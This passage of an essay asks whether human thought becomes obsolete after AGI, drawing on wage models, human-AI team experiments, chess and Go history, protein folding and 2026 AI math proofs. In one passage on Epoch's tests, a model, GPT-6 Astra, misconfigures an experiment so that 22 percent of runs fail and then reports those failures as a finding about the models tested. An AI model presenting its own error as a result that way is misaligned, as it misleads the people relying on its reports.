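Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works out what a fixed supply of land could do to pay. Barnett treats AGIs as additional workers in a standard formula:

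output = technology × laborᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

If labor and capital both grow by a factor of g while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of g⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital would halve wages, and a millionfold increase would cut them to a quarter.

Barnett expects that better technology may outweigh this for many years. It can't do so forever, because even one percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

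Comparative advantage would not keep wages from falling below what workers need to live. Suppose an hour of someone's work saves an employer 50 cents' worth of compute, but the worker needs a dollar an hour for food and shelter. They could agree on 40 cents and both gain, but the worker couldn't live on it. In an economy without AGI, wages can't stay that low, because workers would die or leave and the rest would become scarce. AGIs could replace the lost workers, as motor vehicles replaced horses that were no longer worth the cost of keeping. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the principle guarantees neither enough jobs nor pay above any particular level.

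Tabarrok points out that a large influx of AI workers would make capital more profitable, so people would invest more, which could eventually bring wages back to their previous level. That recovery could be slow, and it might never be complete if land or another fixed input limited production. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much the economy relies on inputs whose supply is fixed.

Barnett stresses that people could earn very low wages without being poor, because they could live on dividends, public payments or charity. Their work would still save 50 cents' worth of compute an hour, but those with another income might see little reason to do it, and output would hardly change if they stopped.

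### Work that people want from people

Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin suggests that a virtual kohen could collect the money, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

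Thompson and colleagues do not think such work changes the conclusion about growth, because output can keep rising as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks. For example, take the formula with an elasticity of two, and suppose that total output is (√machine work + √human work)², with 10,000 units of machine work and one of human work. The wage is 101, compared with 1 without machines, and it keeps rising as machines do more. Yet output would fall by only 2 percent without people. Human work could therefore become much better paid than Restrepo predicts and still not be needed for growth.

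The economist Alex Imas calls this kind of work "relational" and thinks it extends well beyond performers. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas describes a doctor whose patients would pay extra to have a person deliver the diagnosis, even if machines did everything else. Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply, while that of the AI print did not change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist, so this market may be hard to expand.

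Labor's share of income could stay high if people grew tired of machine-made goods and spent most of their money on one another's services. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that doubling all work doubles its value to consumers. The economist Phil Trammell, in the same interview, thinks this possible but unlikely. People have invented many new things to buy since 1400, when a Mongolian might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. The share they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

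Benzell expects labor's share of income to fall a long way but gives less than a 10 percent chance that it will drop below 1 percent within a century of AGI. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economics post, calls a share of practically zero an extreme endpoint that could result if, among other possible conditions, capital and labor were perfect substitutes. Restrepo assumes perfect substitution within each task.

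### Slower growth in compute

The second premise, that compute grows without bound, may also fail. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. Chips for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly offset this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware.

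Cost could also slow automation. One analysis that Thompson and colleagues cite estimated that, for visual tasks computers can already do, people would remain the cheaper choice for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. People could remain important indefinitely if compute stopped growing at a modest level, while slower growth in compute would only delay Restrepo's outcome.

Bara questions the first premise instead. If no amount of compute can automate some essential physical tasks, labor keeps a fixed share of income forever in one version of the model. If those tasks only need ten million times as much compute as mental ones, the human share lasts a long time but not forever. In Bara's illustration, machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These dates depend on rough estimates of computing needs and on a workforce of only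 half a million. Even if Bara is right, people would limit output through their physical work, and their thinking would stop being scarce decades before that work did.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh find that wage changes on the way to full automation would depend on how many very complex tasks there are. They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
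| Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Grows at about its historical pace | Rise forever |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Grows far faster | Collapse |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Grows faster still | Collapse |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks | Keeps growing | Collapse, then recover |

Wages can collapse even while people still do some tasks that machines can't. Past a certain level of automation, there are more workers than those tasks can use, so some have to do work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead. In the fourth scenario, people invest in so much new equipment that labor eventually becomes scarce again, and wages recover.

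These collapses are consistent with Restrepo's claim that workers gain, because Korinek and Suh start from an economy that already has plenty of machines. In both models, a worker who competes with machines ends up earning what a machine replacement would cost.

Korinek and Suh also consider what would happen if society reserved some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labor would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Deliberately slowing automation could also raise wages, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output. People would then limit production by choice, as the reviewers did in the imaginary laboratory.

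### People who slow the machines down

Restrepo assumes that an hour of human work always adds something. Fradkin doubts this and asks what a person would do in a fully automated chip factory, where they would need food and might only get in the way. Patel makes a similar point about workplaces designed around AI systems, and Trammell agrees that a person who did a tenth of a job there could slow the whole job or lower its quality. Such workplaces would do best with no human help, and human thought would be obsolete there.

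*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more hopeful about the near term. It suggests that people will keep a role in checking AI systems' work and setting their aims, especially where success is hard to measure. But it calls people's advantage in setting aims "strictly provisional", because AI is also getting better at measurement and at simulating what would happen if people acted differently.

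## Experiments that compare machines alone with machines helped by people

Researchers can test whether people help or hinder present-day AI by giving the same tasks to people alone, a machine alone, and people working with the machine. If the team scores higher than the machine, the people are helping. If the scores are equal, the people make no difference, as would be the case with a superintelligence under the "human obsolescence" definition. If the team scores lower, the people are hindering the machine.

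Many studies don't test the machine alone. Suppose people score 60 without AI and 80 with it, while the AI scores 90 by itself. A study without that last test would find that AI helps people, but miss that their involvement lowers the AI's score by 10 points.

### A hundred early experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Because the experiments measured performance in different units, the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

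That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team scored 0.46 above the people alone. When the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 below the AI alone. The second case is more relevant to superintelligence, which would by definition outperform people at nearly everything.

The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks where they chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, though with only 34 comparisons this could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks let people supply an idea while the AI does the routine parts. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the experiments mostly tested people as supervisors. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance.

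### Doctors with GPT-4

Most of the AI in those experiments was older and more specialized than today's chatbots. In 2024, Goh and colleagues tested doctors with GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

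Doctors in the trial had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit to doctors ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The size of GPT-4's lead over doctors working without it was also uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 30 points.

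Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the related possibility that doctors gave the chatbot too little of the case. In the chat logs of two trials, some doctors pasted in the whole case, some summarized it and others typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

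Doctors with AI did better in another trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 doctors worked on five cases about managing a patient's care, and that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They used the same format and scoring as Goh and colleagues, with 70 doctors, but customized GPT-4. It made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent with the AI when they gave their opinion first, and 85 percent when the AI went first.

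The AI alone scored 87 percent according to the paper's results section, and 90 percent according to its abstract. The difference between its score and that of either kind of team could be due to chance, though the AI's score comes from only 30 answers. Better collaboration therefore seems to have removed most of the loss that Goh and colleagues saw. Doctors did much better with the AI's help, but there is no sign that they improved on what the AI scored alone.

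Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI did not always follow the instruction to analyze the case before looking at the doctor's answer. A second opinion is less useful if it depends on the first.

In a smaller study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, the blood specialists did better than the doctors with less relevant experience. Afterward, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. With only 28 doctors, the study could easily have missed real differences, but the result suggests that AI advice can make training matter less to doctors' scores.

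People who get AI advice don't reliably do better even than people working alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw the AI's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than doctors with no AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either difference could be due to chance. The format of the advice had a large effect.

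### The evidence of 2026

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a much larger survey of experiments, this time only with generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new studies appear. The October version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 percent of people without it.

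Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9 percent, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the team fell short of the better partner by 0.35. This is larger than the 0.23 reported in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. Part of it may also come from the method, because choosing whichever partner scored higher tends to select lucky scores, which makes the team look slightly worse than it is.

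Teams did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the division of labor may not be the cause. They included only peer-reviewed papers, and publication takes time, so their survey provides little evidence about the newest models.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) found the opposite of the average result. It reanalyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5 percent right, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 71 percent. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also did better with a weak model that scored 39 percent by itself.

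Riedl and Weidmann argue that people were not just copying the AI, because they improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves.

The gain may not have required a person. A conversation gives an AI several chances to reconsider, and a second AI could also question it and point out mistakes. To test whether human thought in particular helped, researchers would have to compare a person working with an AI to two AIs working together for the same amount of time.

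Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Those who saw the AI's answer did better than people who worked alone when the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong. Overall, they achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement possible for someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's.

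### Why people lower a score or raise it

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| Multiple-choice questions, Riedl and Weidmann | 55.5% | 71% | Above 71% |

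The first two rows come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, but adding people lowered the AI's score on hotel reviews and raised it on birds.

If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right about 88 percent of the time on the reviews and 95 percent of the time on the birds. The bird teams got most of the way to 95 percent. The review teams would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

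When a person reviews a machine's answers, the effect on the score is:

change in score = errors corrected − right answers overturned

Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer corrects half of its 10 errors. That adds five right answers. If the reviewer also overturns one in ten of the 90 right answers, the team loses nine and scores 86. To improve on the machine's score, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than one right answer in 18. If the machine improves to 99 right answers out of 100, the same reviewer corrects half an error on average, and would have to overturn fewer than one right answer in 198. A reviewer who helps the weaker machine can therefore lower the score of the better one while reviewing just as well as before.

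In the experiment with one-way advice, people followed the AI when it was wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effect on human judgment, cites research that found people also discount AI when it is right. The review concludes that where AI is already stronger and decisions can be checked, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless the collaboration was designed to prevent this.

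*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyzes this question mathematically, taking into account how closely the partners' errors coincide and how well confidence tracks accuracy.

Pooling many opinions spares a team from deciding whom to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI made systematically different errors that canceled out. Adding an AI to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding doctors to a group of AIs. This is the best medical evidence that human thought can still help when AI is strong, though more accurate or more varied AI models could change that.

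People can also contribute information that the machine lacks. In the diagnosis trials, the doctor and the AI read the same written case, so the doctor had no such advantage. In a clinic, the doctor may see that a patient is short of breath or seems to be hiding something. Somebody also has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before the case can be written. The trials leave out this work, so they probably understate what doctors add. An AI that interviewed patients and ordered tests itself would take over some of it.

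### Open-ended work

A medical case or a multiple-choice question takes minutes, and the experimenters who chose it know what a good answer looks like. Much valuable work takes days and has no answer key. Tests of such work usually compare the AI with a professional and don't include a person and an AI working together, so they show whether the AI could produce acceptable work alone but not how much a person would add.

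Epoch AI ran such a test on its own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models by the standards they apply to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

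Hong and colleagues count 65 percent of the pieces of work as failures, because they would have rejected or revised each one if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a cluttered graph where a human designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

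*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the employee standard, even though the two named models had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. If such a model also preferred its own output to better human work, it would be bad at deciding when to ask people for help.

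For these tasks, human thought is still the limiting factor. Epoch would have almost no acceptable work without people to find and fix the mistakes, and it could finish more if those people had more time. But this can change quickly for a single task. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it.

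Tests on paid freelance projects show a change in the same direction. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a benchmark in which human judges compare AI's work with a paid professional's. The best AI agent at the benchmark's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that Epoch tested, did so on 15.8 percent, more than six times the share. The professional's work was still better on the rest.

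AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent tackles the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. In tests on two papers, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research. The graders may have marked the work too harshly, because they knew it came from an AI and may have preferred their own approach. On the other hand, the agents started with questions that people had already judged worth asking.

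Hardly any of these experiments test whether people are still needed to choose the question. Epoch's comes closest, because its tasks included planning research projects. The models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

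## The record of chess, Go and other fields where machines already lead

Most experiments on people working with AI last an hour or two. Chess provides decades of evidence, because machines overtook the best players in the 1990s and people have kept playing since, against one another and in teams with machines.

Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997, as the world's top-rated player, he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later, in León, Spain, he played a match against another grandmaster in which both players had a computer's help.

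### How long people improved on the engines

Freestyle chess tournaments let players use any programs, or engines, they liked. Players call a person with an engine a centaur. According to a history by the pseudonymous player Ozymandias (2019), eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 offered $132,000 in prizes. Two American amateurs with three computers won the 2005 event against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov, quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, credits their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions.

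Even then, whether centaurs outperformed engines depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Ken Regan, used a stronger engine from 2013 to grade 850 centaur performances and about as many by engines alone. Centaurs produced 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched the stronger engine's choices, but they did slightly worse than the engines in a ranking by average size of mistakes.

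The two groups met directly in a 2014 tournament. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between them after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for about 56 percent of the points. They were lucky to have White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. Adjusted for an even split of colours, their score would be about 54 percent.

Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought people helped by managing the engine's time, comparing several engines and choosing promising openings. People also made mistakes. In one game, Erdogan Günes trusted engines that rated a position as a draw and missed a winning move. His opponent had noticed the move because a different engine was analyzing it at the time.

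By 2017 centaurs, or humans playing with engines, had almost lost their advantage over engines playing alone. Interim tournament tables in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gave 11.5 points from 20 games to Zor, listed as an engine playing alone, and 11 to the best centaurs. The comparison is rough because the tournament's records sometimes got the playing mode wrong. In another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias agreed that a centaur still played better but called the choice "more a question of style than one of strength". About nine games in ten were draws, and a mouse slip could matter more than a player's understanding of chess.

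The person's main job in centaur chess had been to choose between engines when they recommended different moves, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Programs can now make that choice too. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten systems with different strategies, starting from the company's chess program AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

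*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) offers some evidence that a weaker partner can still help. Shoresh paired a superhuman engine with a program that imitates human players and found that the team had high potential to outperform either partner alone. But a second program learned to recognize which partner had the advantage, and did so better than an expert. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution need not disappear as machines improve, because it can move from judging positions to coordinating engines. That shift did happen in chess, but machines then learned to coordinate engines too.

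### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. If human thought still improved on engine play, it should produce wins in these games. Draw rates for these games come from Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, and from the federation's yearly *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani 2025, 2026).

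| World championship final | Started | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013 | 90.1% of games finished by June 2015 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 of 136 games |
| 34th | 2024 | Every game finished by August 2026 |

All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because one player died. The ten opponents credited with those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. The federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, and started it with 15.

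In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) reports winning the 32nd championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Some years earlier, thorough research could still beat an engine. In one game, Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. The engines of the time recommended a line that led to a draw because they could not search far enough ahead to find the win. Engines based on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions, have since removed most such opportunities.

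Edwards thinks very slow plans may be people's main remaining hope. In a game from the 32nd final, Edwards spent 37 moves getting the opponent to advance a pawn one more square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves. The game ended in a draw.

Draws alone don't prove that the people contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so two players who almost never make a mistake will draw whether or not a person has helped. A better engine would not win many more games either. Still, for producing the best possible chess, human thought now looks obsolete, since adding it hardly changes the results. It was the limiting factor until the 1990s and then helpful but not needed for perhaps twenty years. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, by the blogger Jason Collins,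 quotes Kasparov calling the whole period of competition between people and machines "a tiny dot on the historical timeline".

### What people learned from the machines

Human players got better after the machines overtook them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's decision was then:

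quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the player's move 52 percent, the player scores 97. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move at which each game differed from every earlier game in their records and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differed at move 10 scores 50.

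The quality of human play in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points on average and new ones by about 1.1, so new moves went from being 0.6 points worse than familiar ones to only 0.1 points worse.

Quality also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's, and among replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's recommended sequence, so the players were not simply memorizing the engines' moves. However, players train with programs much like KataGo, so some of the gain the study found may reflect a shared style.

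*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also finds that professionals have come to play more like engines, sustaining positions where distant parts of the board depend more strongly on one another. Openings seem to have changed less over the long term. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a research review, reports that superhuman AI disrupted them only modestly and briefly when viewed against four centuries of recorded games.

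The improvement did little for the machines, since AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. People may also become less useful as partners to machines if they all learn from the same one and come to share its blind spots. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) finds that players who have had more feedback from AI use a narrower range of openings.

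Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas that no human game contained. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero rated best with worse lines from its search, and looked for patterns in its internal calculations that separated the two. To check that a pattern was a usable idea, they taught it to an earlier version of AlphaZero and tested whether that version found better moves in new positions. They also discarded patterns that human games could explain just as well.

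Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Schut and colleagues report gains of 6 to 42 percentage points, though the fourth player's scores work out to a gain of 9, not 6. The four players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. In one puzzle, AlphaZero would give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are usually worth much less, to gain a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who tried that puzzle had chosen a more natural move.

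The experiment had four players and no comparison group, so it is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, or had easier puzzles the second time. The result gives some support to Deutsch's view that people can come to understand a machine's discoveries. But the grandmasters had nothing to teach AlphaZero, and they still missed more than half of its moves after the lesson.

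### The audience for human play

The money in chess has gone to people playing without machines. The 2026 Candidates Tournament, which chooses the challenger for the world title, had a record minimum prize fund of €1,000,000, according to FIDE's *Blend of generations*. That is several times the combined prize money of all eight freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008, in which players could use computers, although the freestyle games were probably better chess. Ozymandias counts only three freestyle tournaments worth mentioning in the decade after those eight. GamesBeat's *Unbeatable Magnus Carlsen takes chess prize at Esports World Cup* (2026) reports that Carlsen won his second straight chess title at the event that year.

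Prize money measures audience size only indirectly, because it depends on what sponsors will pay. But the prizes would be hard to explain if spectators mainly wanted the best moves, since anyone can get better ones from a free program. Spectators want to see what a person will do under pressure, which an engine can't show them.

People also keep playing when their own thinking hardly affects the result. Entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence chess championship rose 23 percent in 2026, to 221. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments are now draws, and that a test tournament will score some draws higher than others. A player who finishes a drawn game with more material can get three points to the opponent's one. The organizers are trying to make results depend on the players again.

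### Why protein research is a closer comparison

Board games may be a poor guide to science. Their rules never change, and the final position determines the winner, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. The goal of a game is also given, whereas a scientist has to find a question worth asking and may wait years to learn whether the answer was right. Engines seem to be approaching perfect play in chess, but nobody knows of a similar limit on useful discoveries.

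Protein research is closer to the rest of science than chess or Go. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape strongly affects what it does in the body. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, because researchers have to make and purify the protein, then often crystallize it for X-ray analysis or freeze it for an electron microscope. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions came close to the accuracy of experiments for many proteins.

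By 2022, AlphaFold's public database contained predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out in half a century. Laboratories add roughly 14,000 experimental structures a year, so they would need about 14,000 years to produce 200 million.

Biologists still do experiments, because a predicted shape can be wrong, especially where a protein is flexible, and a single shape doesn't show how the protein moves or how it behaves in a crowded cell. AlphaFold's first set of predictions for human proteins placed only 58 percent of the amino acids with high confidence. Experimenters now often start from its predictions, which can save them much of the work. AlphaFold also depended on earlier experiments, since it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined, whereas AlphaZero learned chess without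 using human games.

Now that protein shapes are plentiful, the harder problem is learning what a protein does in a living body and whether changing it would help a patient. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, most often because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. A protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they can't learn from the shape whether they have picked the right protein for the disease.

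A little more human thought would now add almost nothing to predicting the shape of an ordinary protein. It could add much more to choosing which proteins to study, since laboratories can study only a tiny fraction of the 200 million and a good choice can save years. As with the printing press, people make that choice only because the machine can't. Protein folding was also an unusually well-defined problem, with a known target and an agreed way to score the answers.

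## Mathematics and computer science after the AI proofs of 2026

Many mathematical problems are as well defined as protein folding, and mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments or clinical trials. If machines can stop human thought from being the limiting factor in any field, mathematics and theoretical computer science should be among the first. The AI proofs of 2026 are therefore the closest thing yet to a real test of whether machines can do this, although machines that succeed in these fields may still struggle where answers are harder to check.

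### Hundreds of results at once

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Ten more results followed in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, according to an OpenAI passage in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

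On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had broken the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and that the other two depended on it.

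*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems the model tried. People had failed to solve any of these problems, so the low rate doesn't mean that people are better at them.

The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a $1,000 proof would cost about a dollar after five years.

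One of the October proofs came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of a certain function within a strip lie on the strip's center line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros in only a sliver of the strip, and the model ruled them out in a quarter of it. On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The VP versus VNP question is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the still-open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

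djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year. The ranking goes by how often papers mention a problem, so it may miss questions that matter only to specialists. One might suspect that machines mostly find counterexamples, which can take more searching than insight. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

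It is hard to tell how much people contributed to these results. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders can't tell whether the model is a step toward AGI or works only where software can verify the answer. The release also had no equivalent of the medical trials, which compared an AI working alone with the same AI working with a doctor.

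The proofs depend on earlier human thought, much as AlphaFold depended on laboratory data. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favorite trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two very different problems. This dependence on past work doesn't settle whether the next proof needs any new human work.

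### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver must set each of n variables to yes or no so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves three variables. For example, someone planning a party might require at least one of Ann coming, Ben coming or Cara staying home. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts.

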